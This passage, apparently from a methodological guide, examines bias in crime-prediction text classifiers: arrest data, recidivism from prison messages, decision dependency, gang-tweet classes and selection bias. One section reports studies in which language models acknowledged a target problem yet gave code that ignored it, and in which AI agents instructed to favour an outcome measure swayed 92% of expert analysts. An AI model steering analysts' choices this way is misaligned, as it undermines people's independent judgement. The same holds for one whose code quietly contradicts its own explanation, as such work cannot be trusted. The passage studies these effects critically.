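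So the two sides disagree less about the facts than about what a fair outcome requires. Arrest for violence does fairly well if it only has to be right about the two races on average. But a classifier scores individuals, and being right on average does little to make their scores accurate. If people in Memphis and Nashville committed simple assault equally often, a classifier trained on arrests would learn to give texts from Memphis about half the score of texts from Nashville. Those harmed would include future victims in Memphis, most of them Black. Similarly, because so few rapes lead to an arrest, a program that predicts arrests for violence will underrate people likely to commit rape.

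Fogliato and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of the offender's race by adjusting for the circumstances of each crime. The estimated effect varied with the type of case. In rapes and simple assaults, for instance, White offenders seemed less likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was Black, but generally more likely when the victim was White. A single correction factor for race would therefore be wrong for many of the people it was applied to.

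The data also leave out unreported crimes and count most Hispanic people as White, and some of the arrests will have been wrongful. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. That is about right for drug offences but a little too strong for violence, since victims who saw their attacker provide at least a rough check.

### Predicting a return to prison from messages

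In *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures*, since revised, Nath, Hong and colleagues (2025) chose return to prison as the outcome to predict from written messages. The messages came from low-security correctional units in the American Midwest for people with a history of crime and addiction. As part of their therapy, residents send each other short notes that praise helpful behaviour (affirmations) or point out broken rules (corrections).

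The study covered about 123,000 messages among 982 women and 83,000 among 1,649 men. State records showed that 213 of the women (22%) and 420 of the men (25%) were reincarcerated within three years, and gave the dates.

The researchers ran each message through BERT, an older language model that represents a text as a list of 768 numbers. They averaged these lists over either all the messages a resident had sent or all those the resident had received. They then fitted a statistical model to predict a return to prison from the averaged numbers. They trained it on four fifths of the residents and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the groups until every resident had been in a test group. They also tried adjusting BERT itself to the task.

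They report the results as an AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who returned to prison than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect program would get 1. Unlike precision and recall, the AUC does not depend on a threshold.

The AUC was just above 0.5 for predictions that used only what was known when residents arrived, which was their race, age, education and total score on a standard risk questionnaire. The AUC rose to between 0.70 and 0.72 when the messages were included.

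This is a clear improvement, partly because the starting point was so low. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in courts, cites AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools used before trial. The messages only brought the prediction up to the ordinary level for such tools. The questionnaire may also have predicted less well here than it should have. The researchers had only its total score, and the men's data include a total of 354 on a questionnaire with 54 questions, presumably a typing error.

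An AUC of 0.70 also allows many mistakes. Suppose the scores of the men who returned to prison and of those who did not follow bell curves of equal width, and staff flag the quarter of the men with the highest scores. Of the 412 men flagged, about 184 would return to prison and 228 would not.

The averages cover each resident's whole stay, typically about 120 days. Nath and colleagues suggest that staff could update the scores during the stay and give more help to residents at higher risk. A score from the first two weeks would use far fewer messages and might well be less accurate than the published one.

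People can return to prison for a new robbery or for breaking a condition of release, such as by missing an appointment or failing a drug test. The outcome in this study has only two values, returned or not, so it does not separate parole violations from new crimes. The difference between returns to prison and new crimes could be large for people with a history of addiction. Closer supervision also uncovers more violations, just as heavier policing uncovers more offences.

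The programme itself may account for some of the returns to prison. The study includes people who left without graduating, about 130 women (13%) and 180 men (11%). If courts sent many of them to prison for failing the programme, the messages may partly have predicted who would fail it. Corrections for broken rules would be good evidence that someone would fail the programme, but much weaker evidence that they would commit a crime later.

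Race was among the facts the study had about residents on arrival, and those facts together predicted almost nothing. The gain from the messages therefore cannot have come simply from revealing whether a resident was White. It could still have come from something else that affects detection, such as the kind of neighbourhood a resident returned to.

The scores based on messages *received* raise a different concern, because they rate a person by what other people wrote. If other residents disliked someone and corrected them more often for the same behaviour, that person could get a higher score without writing any messages.

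### When past decisions changed the outcome

Suppose staff in such a unit read the messages and give extra counselling to residents who seem likely to relapse. If the counselling works, it will keep some of them from returning to prison, and the records will make these residents look safer than they were before it. This is an example of decision dependency, in which past decisions about people change the outcomes later recorded for them.

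In an invented example, a hundred residents write about cravings. Of people like them, 50% return to prison without counselling and 20% return with it. Staff counsel 60 of the hundred, and 12 of those 60 return. So do 20 of the other 40, for a total of 32. Another hundred residents write mostly about quarrels. None of them gets counselling, and 35 return.

A classifier trained on these records gives the residents with cravings a score of 0.32 and those with quarrels a score of 0.35. If staff use the scores to decide who needs counselling, they will move counselling away from the people who gain the most from it.

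In statistical notation, X is the program's input, here the content of the messages, and Y is the recorded outcome, 1 for a return to prison and 0 otherwise. E[Y | X] is the average of Y among people with the same X, under the decisions staff actually made. For the residents with cravings, it is 0.32. Y(0) is the outcome a person would have had without the intervention, and E[Y(0) | X] is its average among people with the same X, which is 0.50 for these residents. An ordinary classifier estimates E[Y | X], but staff need E[Y(0) | X] to decide who needs help.

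One fix is to train only on people who did not get the intervention. Among the 40 residents with cravings whom staff did not counsel, 20 returned, which gives the correct 50%. Another is to count each of those 40 two and a half times, so that they represent all 100 residents with cravings, including the 60 whom staff did counsel.

Both repairs need assumptions. Among residents who wrote similar messages, staff must not have chosen whom to counsel based on anything else linked to risk. If they picked the 60 who seemed riskiest in person, the remaining 40 are unusually safe, and the estimate will be too low. Statisticians call this assumption conditional ignorability. Some people with each kind of message must also have gone without counselling, a requirement called overlap. If staff had counselled all hundred, the records would not show what happens without counselling. The messages must also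 date from before the decision, because later ones may already reflect the counselling.

A criminal justice decision can change either part of the formula for the recorded rate. Counselling may reduce offending. Detention prevents a person from offending outside while it lasts, so if a developer records detained defendants as "not rearrested", the people whom judges thought most dangerous will look the safest. Surveillance can raise the recorded rate even if a person's behaviour stays the same, because officers who watch somebody more closely detect more of what that person does.

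A new classifier also affects the outcomes recorded after it is deployed. Liu, Raji and colleagues argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) that deploying a prediction system is a change of policy, since it alters what officials decide and thereby what happens to people. If police watch the people a classifier flags, next year's arrests will partly reflect this year's flags. A developer who retrains the classifier on those arrests needs data on who was flagged and what the police did in response.

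### Whether language models choose the right target

Developers increasingly ask a language model to write the code for a predictive program, and may let it choose which outcome to predict. Zhang and Coston tested how well 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic handle decision dependency in child welfare, healthcare and employment, but not crime. In the child-welfare task, hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report about a child, and they need to know the risk to the child if they don't. The data also included children whose families had been investigated and perhaps helped.

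Each request described the problem and the data, and asked for code. Some requests added nothing else, some explained in plain language how the decision affects the outcome, and some stated the target, the assumption and the method. The table shows how often the code used the right target. The researchers tested six models in August 2026 and five newer ones in September.

| Guidance in the request | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
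|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | August | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | September | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Setting explained | August | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Setting explained | September | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and method | August | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and method | September | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Newer models did much better, but without guidance they still mostly failed in two of the three settings. Zhang and Coston suspect that the employment task was easier because its data are well known in research on cause and effect, and the models may have been trained on them. If so, the child-welfare and healthcare results are the better guide to an unfamiliar police dataset. A plain description of how the decision affects the outcome was enough to fix the problem in the newer models.

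Reading the explanation that comes with the code is not enough to check it. When the request gave no guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses acknowledged the problem but included code that did nothing about it. Most of these responses warned that the code predicted outcomes under past decisions, but a hurried reader could miss the warning. The responses also seldom stated the assumptions that the repair depends on. When the request said to train only on people without the intervention, at least one assumption appeared in 21% of the newer models' responses with suitable code, and in 2% of the older models'.

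Another language model did most of the scoring, and its verdicts on the newer models' code matched a human author's in 104 of 105 checked cases. Nobody ran the code, so the results cover the choice of target but not the accuracy of the finished programs.

The target can also be wrong for reasons other than decision dependency. In the healthcare task, code that passed the test still predicted cost instead of medical need. In the child-welfare task, the outcome was a new report about the child, which depends on who is watching the family and whether they are willing to report it. A language model that handled past decisions perfectly could still treat arrests as if they were offences.

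Developers also can't count on noticing when an AI agent suggests a bad outcome measure. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which researchers randomly instructed AI agents to favour one outcome measure over another. Of the expert analysts who worked with these agents, 92% chose the measure their agent favoured.

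## Choosing the classes

After choosing an outcome, developers must choose the classes. If two kinds of text share a class, nobody who sees only the output can tell them apart.

### Why "criminal" is a hard class

Whether an act is a crime depends on the law of the place and the year. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, include assisting suicide in their classification of offences but acknowledge that the behaviour they describe may not be criminal in every state. According to AllThatStats' *Crime and Criminal Justice Statistics*, an online guide, people in Western countries could legally trade and use methamphetamine until the second half of the 20th century. A classifier trained on labels from one state or decade applies the law of that state or decade wherever and whenever people use it.

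The text often lacks the facts that determine whether there is a crime. The Polish border guard's tool, for example, also searches Belarusian pages, where an advert for cheap cigarettes can read the same whether or not a crime is involved. The seller may be trading legally in Belarus, and the crime may begin only when a buyer takes the cigarettes across the border without paying duty.

Crimes also have little in common apart from being against the law. Kuang, Brantingham and Bertozzi (2017), in *Crime Topic Modeling*, count 226 crime codes in Los Angeles police records, for acts as different as identity theft and kidnapping. A report of a forged cheque shares few words with a report of a stabbing. The class "criminal" therefore combines smaller classes, and the classifier will usually be best at detecting those with the most training examples.

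Statisticians who compare countries have the same problem, because national figures follow each country's criminal law, as *ICCS Brief 1 Attrition 2023* (2023) explains. The International Classification of Crime for Statistical Purposes, published by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), avoids this by classifying acts and events by behaviour instead of legal provisions. Developers can do the same by having annotators label behaviour, for example whether a text offers untaxed cigarettes for sale, while a lawyer keeps a separate list of the behaviours that are offences where the tool is used. If the law changes, the lawyer can update the list without anyone having to relabel the texts.

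### Twenty-six codes and three classes

In *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence*, Patton, McKeown and colleagues (2016) studied about 800 tweets by a 17-year-old gang member in Chicago and the people she communicated with. Most dated from the weeks around a friend's death and then her own. Social workers drew up 26 codes for what the tweets expressed, and the team merged these into three classes before training a classifier on them.

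| Class | What it took in |
|---|---|
| Aggression | Insults, threats, bragging, hypervigilance, challenges to authority |
| Grief (later "loss") | Distress, sadness, loneliness, death |
| Other | General conversation, discussions about women, happiness |

An alert marked "aggression" looks the same whether the post threatens to shoot a rival, insults one, shows hypervigilance (constant watchfulness for danger) or challenges authority. A hypervigilant author may be a frightened teenager who expects an attack. A challenge to authority could be an angry post about a death: *Automatically Processing Tweets from Gang-Involved Youth* (Blevins, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2016) describes one that curses the police, who had killed a friend. A threat may call for a warning to the rival, while a frightened author needs protection and an angry remark about the police may need no response.

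A class this broad can produce bias even if every label is right and the classifier makes no mistakes. In an invented example, a lightly policed neighbourhood and a heavily policed one each produce 1,000 posts, including ten threats. Another ten posts defy the police in the lightly policed neighbourhood, compared with fifty in the heavily policed one, where officers stop people more often. A perfect detector of "aggression" flags 20 posts from the lightly policed neighbourhood and 60 from the heavily policed one. Anyone who assumes that every flagged post is a threat will be wrong about half of those from the lightly policed neighbourhood and five sixths of those from the heavily policed one.

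The researchers merged the codes partly because Patton and colleagues found that most fell into three broad groups, and partly because close reading by hand had given them few tweets to work with. The 800 tweets averaged about 31 for each of the 26 codes, and the rarer codes would have had only a handful. Merging also suited Blevins and colleagues' aim of alerting community outreach groups. They preferred to flag too many tweets rather than too few, so that outreach workers could decide when to step in. A worker who reads the tweet and knows the neighbourhood might reasonably visit its author in any of these cases, and a needless visit does little harm.

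The same classes would suit a police intelligence unit badly. Patton and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they intended to offer their tools to government as well as community organisations. In *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018), Chang, Zhong and colleagues said they would rely on violence prevention organisations to decide whether and when to involve the police. That safeguard affects how the classifier's output is used, but the classifier still gives threats and complaints the same label.

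Separating grief from aggression proved useful. Patton, Rambow and colleagues (2018), in *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth*, analysed 2,256 tweets from 235 users. A tweet expressing loss was followed by 13% more aggressive tweets the next day and 21% more the day after, with no clear effect later. That gives outreach workers about two days to offer grief counselling. But only 25 of the users moved from loss to aggression, and the study measured aggressive tweets rather than shootings. *A human-machine partnered approach for identifying social media signals* notes that nobody had yet determined how closely aggressive posts and offline violence are related.

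The meaning of "aggression" also varied between papers. In the study of the 235 users, it covered insults, threats, mentions of physical violence and a wish for retribution, while Chang and colleagues kept the five original kinds. A witness's description of a beating might count as aggressive under the first definition, while a nonviolent boast might count only under the second. Aggression scores from the two projects would therefore measure somewhat different things.

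### One answer for a mixed text

Chang and colleagues had 4,936 tweets, of which 329 were labeled "aggression", 734 "loss" and 3,873 "other". Their program tests each tweet for aggression first. If the aggression score is below a threshold, it tests for loss, and it labels the remaining tweets "other". When somebody mourns a friend and vows revenge in the same tweet, the program can report the aggression or the loss, but not both.

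Tweets that express both aggression and loss may be rare. The scores that Blevins and colleagues published imply that only one of the 50 tweets labelled as aggression or loss in their test set was labelled as both. But such a tweet may be posted just as grief is turning into a plan for revenge, which is when outreach workers most want to know.

Police statistics have had a similar rule. *Hierarchical approaches to Text-based Offense Classification* (Choi, Kilmer and colleagues, 2023) explains that, for decades, the main US crime figures counted only the most severe crime in each incident. A robbery that ended in a killing was counted as a homicide and not as a robbery. The FBI retired that system in January 2021. Non-criminal categories have the same weakness. *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2024) observes that police often meet people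 with several overlapping problems, such as mental illness and homelessness, who do not fit neatly into predefined categories.

The usual remedy is to ask a separate yes-or-no question for each class. In *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018) switched to separate questions for aggression, loss and substance use because more than one may apply to a tweet. In *Improving Problem-Oriented Policing with Natural Language Processing*, Dixon (2023) trained separate models on burglary reports to tell whether the burglar stole a vehicle, whether the burglar used force, and whether the burglary involved only an outbuilding. In the earlier example of the woman who describes being beaten by her husband, an annotator could answer yes to "describes violence" and no to "the author is the offender".

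### What collects in "other"

The "other" class hides whatever subjects the designers did not name, which is easy to overlook because nobody acts on that class. In Chang and colleagues' data, it holds 78% of the tweets, on subjects from friendship to drugs. Blandfort and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, gave drugs a separate class, so a tweet about smoking marijuana would fall under "other" in the first project but under drugs in the second.

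The share of crimes classed as "other" depends heavily on how many classes are named. Kuang and colleagues summarise 1,027,168 crimes in Los Angeles under twelve headings, and the largest is "other miscellaneous crime", with 329,334, or 32%. The police's own code of that name covers only 10,522 of the roughly 711,000 crimes whose descriptions the researchers analysed. Most of the other crimes under that heading had specific police codes, such as battery and identity theft, but the summary had no heading for them.

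*KLCBL* (2024), a paper about a classifier for police incident reports, uses only the classes "telecom fraud", "non-telecom fraud" and "general incidents". Presumably a stabbing and a noise complaint both count as general incidents. These classes are fine for a police force that only wants to find fraud cases, but the output would be of little use to anyone studying violence.

New kinds of crime also tend to be classed as "other" at first. The FBI's newer reporting system had no category for hacking until 2017. Choi and colleagues leave unused numbers in their list of offences so that others can add categories later. A developer can look for missing classes by reading a random sample of the texts in "other" every few months.

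### From an act to a person

All of the Chicago classes describe tweets, but "this tweet is aggressive" easily becomes "this is an aggressive person". Chang and colleagues cite research that classifies Twitter profiles as belonging to gang members. Blandfort and colleagues mention a City of Chicago algorithm meant to predict who is most likely to be involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. This repeats the problem of a merged class, since an officer given a name from such a list cannot tell whether to protect or investigate that person. Critics also objected that the algorithm might pick up racial bias through prior convictions.

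A classifier's errors add up when its labels for texts are used to label their author. Chang and colleagues' best model had a precision of 38.3% and a recall of 46.4% for aggression. In a set of 329 aggressive tweets and 4,607 others, it would find about 153 of the aggressive tweets and wrongly flag about 246 of the others, a false positive rate of 5.3%. If a police force labelled anyone with at least one flagged tweet as aggressive, and the errors occurred at random, someone who had posted ten tweets, none of them aggressive, would have a 42% chance of being labelled aggressive. After fifty such tweets, the chance would be 94%.

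Real errors cluster among people whose ordinary writing resembles the aggressive examples, rather than occurring at random. Fewer people would therefore get the label than this calculation suggests, but the same kinds of people would get it repeatedly.

A label on a person also tends to outlast the act that prompted it. Chang and colleagues compared a version of their model that used an author's recent tweets and exchanges with particular people with one that used an average of everything the author had posted. The first version scored 0.7 points higher in F1, averaged over the three classes. The gain is small, but it fits their view that a fixed profile stereotypes people whose mood changes from week to week.

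### What offence codes leave out

A developer might use the offence codes already in police files instead of inventing classes. These codes are meant to distinguish offences clearly for legal purposes, and they omit much of what happened. Kuang and colleagues describe a man who robs a shop at gunpoint at night and a sex worker who lures a client to a quiet spot and takes his money at knifepoint. Both crimes are armed robbery, but police would try to prevent them in quite different ways.

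To see how much detail is lost in the crime codes, the researchers ran an algorithm that sorts short police descriptions into 20 topics by the words that tend to occur together. Of the cases coded as assault with a deadly weapon, 18% fell into a topic marked by words for punching and kicking, 19% into one marked by handguns and demands for money, and 19% into one marked by arguments and pushing. The rest were spread across the other topics. The method can treat one crime as a mixture, such as part robbery and part assault.

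Finer legal codes do not necessarily help, because the text may not contain the distinction. Homicide and aggravated assault differ in whether the victim dies. When Kuang and colleagues sorted 40,208 descriptions of these two crimes, the groups reflected the weapon used, and homicides made up at most 11.8% of any group. The word "homicide" appeared in the descriptions of only 11 of 1,593 homicides. The descriptions averaged about 19 words, and the researchers concluded that the text contained too little information for a program to assign the official codes by itself.

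Court files can supply some of the missing detail. Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) note in *What Are the Facts?* that administrative data usually record only the section of the penal code. Slovak verdicts also contain an official description of what the offender did, which a language model extracted almost exactly from 92% of 400 test verdicts. Developers could label those descriptions by behaviour, but would only have examples from cases that reached a court.

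### Finer classes and fewer examples

A class that is too broad can be split, but each part then has fewer examples. Chang and colleagues kept the merged classes because the task was difficult even with three. Their best model reached an F1 of 75.9 for loss but only 42.0 for aggression. Aggression had fewer than half as many examples as loss and covers five rather different things, and either could explain the gap. In Blandfort and colleagues' data, a majority of annotators agreed on 78% of the tweets that anybody had marked as loss but only 40% of those that anybody had marked as aggression, which suggests that aggression is a vague class. But Chang and colleagues' annotators agreed slightly more about aggression than about loss.

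The next table divides the 329 aggressive tweets by kind, using invented counts. As in Chang and colleagues' study, 64% of the tweets are for training, 20% for testing and the remaining 16% for tuning.

| Kind | Tweets | For training | For testing | Effect of one missed tweet on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 120 | 77 | 24 | 4 points |
| Bragging | 80 | 51 | 16 | 6 points |
| Threats | 60 | 38 | 12 | 8 points |
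| Challenges to authority | 39 | 25 | 8 | 13 points |
| Hypervigilance | 30 | 19 | 6 | 17 points |
| All aggression | 329 | 211 | 66 | 1.5 points |

A model would have to learn what a threat looks like from 38 tweets full of slang and private references. The test set would also be too small to show whether it had succeeded. If the model found 6 of the 12 threats, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

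Still, a mediocre detector of threats may be more useful than a better detector of aggression. About 38 of every 100 tweets that the best model flagged as aggression were aggressive. If 60 in 329 of the aggressive tweets are threats, about seven of every 100 flagged tweets are threats. A separate threat detector with a precision of 20% would find 20 per 100 flagged, almost three times as many. It would be worse only if it missed many more of the threats, which could happen because it would have so few examples to learn from.

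Merging classes can also make a classifier look better than it is. Blevins and colleagues tried detecting aggression and loss separately and then as a single class. The counts in this table follow from their published precision and recall, and the last column gives the F1 of a program that flags every tweet.

| Class to find | Tweets, of 102 | F1 of the classifier | F1 if every tweet is flagged |
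|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 35 | 56.0 | 51.1 |
| Loss | 16 | 55.6 | 27.1 |
| Aggression or loss | 50 | 67.8 | 65.8 |

The merged class has the highest F1, but mostly because it covers half of the tweets. The classifier beats the program that flags everything by only two points on this class, compared with 28 points on the loss class. Developers who choose their classes by F1 alone will tend to choose classes that are too broad.

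Narrow classes can work well with enough training data. Choi and colleagues trained a program on 313,209 hand-coded offence descriptions from 24 US states. It first picks one of six broad types, such as violent or property crime, then a specific offence, and then whether the offence was completed, attempted or only conspired. F1 was between 95.7 and 99.5 for the broad types and between 84.5 and 99.1 for the full codes. The amount of training data was among the most important factors. However, the texts were short descriptions of charges, which usually include the name of the offence.

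Narratives are harder to classify. In *Hierarchical Multi-class and Multi-label Text Classification for Crime Report*, Vieira, Santos and colleagues (2025) tested programs on reports from the civil police of Rio de Janeiro, whose database has more than 6.5 million records. With 80 classes, a program that chose a broad group first and then a class within it was right 46.3% of the time, compared with 41.9% for one that chose among all 80 at once. A hierarchy helps, but it does not make up for reports that are vague or fit several classes.

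A hierarchy also lets the program stop at the broad type when its confidence in the specific one is low. This requires detailed labels in the data, so annotators should record the finest distinctions they can make reliably, even if the first classifier uses only three classes. A developer can merge detailed labels in a minute, but splitting a broad one requires someone to read all the texts again.

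The remaining option is to look for more examples of the rare classes. Blandfort and colleagues also trained a program to recognise objects in the pictures attached to tweets. They chose objects based on whether each would be useful for preventing violence, whether a program could detect it and whether they could expect enough examples. They still found only 15 long guns in the Twitter pictures, so they added 105 from Tumblr, another social network, by searching for keywords. However, pictures found this way may look quite different from those that young people in Chicago post.

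## Collecting the texts

After developers choose an outcome and a set of classes, they need example texts for each class. Because criminal texts are rare, developers usually look for positive examples where they expect to find many, such as in police files, the accounts of known offenders or the results of a search for slang. Harmless texts are easy to get, so developers often take a random sample of posts.

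The two classes then come from different places and differ in much more than crime. The writers may differ in age and neighbourhood, and the texts may date from different years. The classifier will learn any of these differences. If the positives date from 2014 and the negatives from 2017, the title of a song popular in 2014 will count as evidence of crime. The test texts usually come from the same two places, so the test scores will look good anyway.

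This is selection bias, and it can occur even if every label is correct.

### Dialect as a shortcut

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 threats from a neighbourhood where most people speak dialect B, and 1,000 harmless posts from the whole city. As a result, 90% of the threats are in dialect B, compared with only 10% of the harmless posts.

| | Threats | Harmless posts | Share that are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
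| Dialect A | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Dialect B | 900 | 100 | 90% |

A program that recognised only the dialect would give every post in dialect B a 90% probability of being a threat. With a threshold of 0.5, it would classify 90% of posts correctly in a test drawn from the same sources. If the police ran it on 10,000 posts from a neighbourhood where everybody writes in dialect B, it would flag all 10,000.

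Real classifiers also use the wording, but the dialect still shifts the score. In this sample, dialect B multiplies the odds that a post is a threat by nine, and dialect A divides them by nine. A slightly rude post might have a 20% probability of being a threat based on its wording alone, or odds of 1 to 4. If wording and dialect are independent evidence, the odds become 9 to 4 in dialect B, a probability of 69%, and 1 to 36 in dialect A, or about 3%.

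The classes here are already equal in size, so the developer has to balance their contents, for example by taking the harmless posts from the neighbourhood the threats came from. If 90% of the harmless posts were also in dialect B, the dialect would carry no information about the class. A pretrained language model could still introduce its own dialect bias.

### Two sets of photographs

A dispute about faces shows how hard it is to rule out a difference between sources after the data has been collected. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) defend an experiment in which they trained programs to tell criminals from non-criminals by the ID photos of 1,856 Chinese men. Of the 730 "criminals", 330 were wanted suspects whose photos the police had published, and a city police department supplied the photos of the other 400. The 1,126 photos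 of non-criminals came from the internet. The best program was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "non-criminal".

Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, object that all the photos of criminals came from one kind of source and all the other photos from another. Any consistent difference between police photos and internet photos would therefore match the labels perfectly, and the program would use it. To show how easily this happens, they trained a simple program on 1,721 police mugshots and 1,721 photos from a public collection of faces. It distinguished held-out photos from the two sets with 95.9% accuracy. It also labelled as criminal 63% of the people in 689 photos from a third collection, presumably almost none of whom had ever been convicted of anything.

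Wu and Zhang had already answered some earlier critics on this point. They said that the police photos were ordinary ID pictures, and that most of the others were official portraits from the websites of organisations such as law firms. They had cropped all the pictures to the face so that the programs could not use white collars as a clue. Adding random noise to mask traces of particular cameras reduced accuracy to 76.9%, still well above 61%. When they assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as proof that the programs had not just memorised the photos.

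The random labels make memorisation unlikely, but they can't show whether the classifier relied on differences between the sources, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with the source as well as with crime. Adding noise can hide a camera's traces, but it doesn't remove the relaxed expressions that a law firm prefers in portraits of its staff. Wu and Zhang also conceded that they could not control for socioeconomic status, and they expected accuracy to drop if they did.

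Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any paper on image classification in which the images for each label come entirely from a separate source. The same rule makes sense for text. The Polish border guard's corpus would pass, because its "interesting" and "non-interesting" snippets came from the same searches.

### Gang members found by hashtag

Balasuriya, Wijeratne and colleagues (2016), in *Finding Street Gang Members on Twitter*, set out to give police a tool for finding gang members' accounts. They searched profile descriptions for hashtags such as #FreeDaGuys, used to support friends in jail, and #RIPDaGuys, used to mourn the dead. They also looked at murdered rappers with gang ties, and at accounts that known gang members followed or retweeted. They then checked each profile by hand for guns, stacks of money, hand signs and threatening slang, and labelled it a gang member's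 only if the pictures and words all indicated gang membership. This gave them 400 gang profiles.

Of the 2,865 other profiles, 2,000 came from a random sample of Twitter users in the United States. The other 865 had turned up in the hashtag searches but seemed to belong to relatives, friends and neighbours. Including them was good practice because these people share the gang members' slang and grief, and a classifier trained without examples of them labelled as harmless would probably flag many of them.

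The best model found 70% of the gang profiles (its recall) with a precision of 90% and an F1 of 77.6, but it covered only the 1,358 profiles that had every type of data, including pictures and music links. With all 3,265 profiles, recall was 64%, precision 88% and F1 73.6. *Word Embeddings to Enhance Twitter Gang Member Profile Identification* (Wijeratne, Balasuriya and colleagues, 2016) raised the F1 to 78.4 on the same profiles by representing words as lists of numbers that reflect how people use them.

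These scores measure agreement with the researchers' idea of a gang member, since nobody checked the 400 profiles against outside evidence of membership. The team deleted the search hashtags before training but left in the kinds of cues it had used for the labels, such as slang and descriptions of the profile pictures. A profile with a gun in the picture was more likely to get the gang label, the program learned to look for guns, and this counted as success in the test. A gang member who posts only about football would not have entered the data.

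Balasuriya and colleagues also ran their classifier on 24,162 new profiles from Los Angeles and from ten Chicago neighbourhoods known for gang activity. That was too many to label, so they looked only at the profiles the classifier flagged. These showed the expected signs of gang membership, though in some cases membership was "less obvious". This check cannot measure recall and gives only a rough idea of precision.

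On the full dataset, the classifier wrongly flagged 1.2% of the non-gang profiles. If 1% of the 24,162 people were gang members, a rough calculation suggests it would find about 154 of them and wrongly flag about 285 others, a precision of 35%. Precision could be even lower, because the residents of those neighbourhoods are more like the 865 relatives and neighbours than like random Twitter users. If all the classifier's false alarms in the original data were among those 865, it wrongly flagged about 4% of them. Developers who have both easy and hard negatives should report the error rate for each separately.

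### Tweets from people affected by gang violence

Labelling gang members from their profiles is less reliable than it looks. *Understanding Lexical Biases When Identifying Gang-Related Social Media Communications* (Murthy, Caramanis and Rudra, 2023) describes a profile with a caption naming the Bloods gang, the word "gang", and pictures of somebody with stacks of money. Balasuriya and colleagues had argued that any reasonable analyst would agree on how to label such profiles. But the Bloods were not on a list of gangs in the area where the user seemed to live, and the captions under the money pictures expressed a longing to see the person in them, who may therefore not have been the user.

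Murthy and colleagues therefore stopped trying to identify gang members and looked instead for people affected by gang violence, whom counsellors, mediators or training programmes might help. They defined "affected" as having a personal relationship with someone involved in the violence, typically a relative or close friend.

The researchers started with two gang-affiliated Chicago teenagers who died in gang violence. One was the 17-year-old whose tweets Patton and colleagues had coded, and the other died in 2017. They took 819 tweets that the first teenager had written or retweeted or that mentioned her, and 708 such tweets for the second. They then picked five people close to each teenager, based on who interacted with or mentioned them most, and added about 2,800 tweets by these people. They labeled all of these roughly 4,300 tweets as positive. The negatives were about 48,000 random English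 tweets posted in the Chicago area between 17 August and 17 September 2017.

The new label is kinder and easier to defend, but the two classes still come from different sources. The positives come from about a dozen accounts in two circles of friends, and some of these tweets are three years older than the negatives. The researchers removed retweets from the random sample, but the teenagers' sets included some. Every tweet by a bereaved friend is labeled positive, whatever its topic, while a tweet by a bereaved stranger in the random sample is labeled negative. Murthy and colleagues say that the random users' need for help is unknown, so some apparent false alarms may be correct.

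They tried several models and preferred logistic regression, which weights features and adds them up, much like the simple word-weight classifier. They compared it with a fixed list of words that earlier work had linked to aggression or loss. The table gives results for three tests, with the shares of positives estimated from the set sizes.

| Tweets in the test | Share positive | Word list: precision | Model: precision | Model: recall |
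|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tweets from accounts used in training | 8% | 8% | 84% | 42% |
| Tweets from an account left out of training | 4% | 3% | 48% | 32% |
| Tweets from the other teenager's circle | 18% | 17% | 93% | 20% |

Flagging tweets at random gives a precision equal to the share of positives, so the word list was no better than chance in any of the tests. The list includes everyday words such as "up", "day", "man" and "home".

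The model's precision is misleading for the same reason. It is highest on the circle the model has never seen, but that test has about six times as many positives for each negative as the test on a left-out account. With that mixture, precision on the left-out account would have been roughly 85% instead of 48%. Recall does not depend on the mixture, and it falls from 42% to 20% as the test moves away from the accounts used in training. The model had evidently learned a good deal about how particular people and their friends write.

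Murthy and colleagues also worried that the model had learned to detect AAE. To check, they used 1.1 million tweets that another program had rated very likely to contain terms associated with AAE. They ranked the 7,500 words that mattered most to one of their models, a random forest, and divided them into groups of 150. They then counted how often each group appeared in these tweets and found that the groups of more important words appeared more often.

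This is a reason for concern, but it is weak evidence of bias. Common words matter more in most text classifiers because a rare word can help classify only a few tweets. The same pattern might appear in tweets by White Chicagoans, which the researchers did not examine. A random forest's importance ranking also does not show whether a word raises or lowers the score, and the researchers preferred a different model. The check does not measure the error rate for AAE. Measuring it would require running the classifier on tweets from people unaffected by gang violence, some in AAE and some not, and comparing how often it flags each group. Murthy and colleagues ask for further evaluation before anyone uses the model.

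The researchers chose people without known criminal records for the positive class so that nobody could treat a prediction as a sign of criminality. This protects people less than the researchers hope, because the output is still a list of people who write like the friends of dead gang members, and a police force could use it as a list of suspects.

### How flags become training data

After a classifier goes into use, it affects which texts its developers collect next. With a threat detector, the cycle runs like this:

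1. The classifier flags some posts, and analysts read them.
2. The analysts record the threats they find. Threats in posts that nobody reads leave no record.
3. Developers retrain the classifier, with the recorded threats as positives and the other posts as negatives.
4. The new version gives higher scores to posts that resemble the recorded ones, so analysts read more of those.

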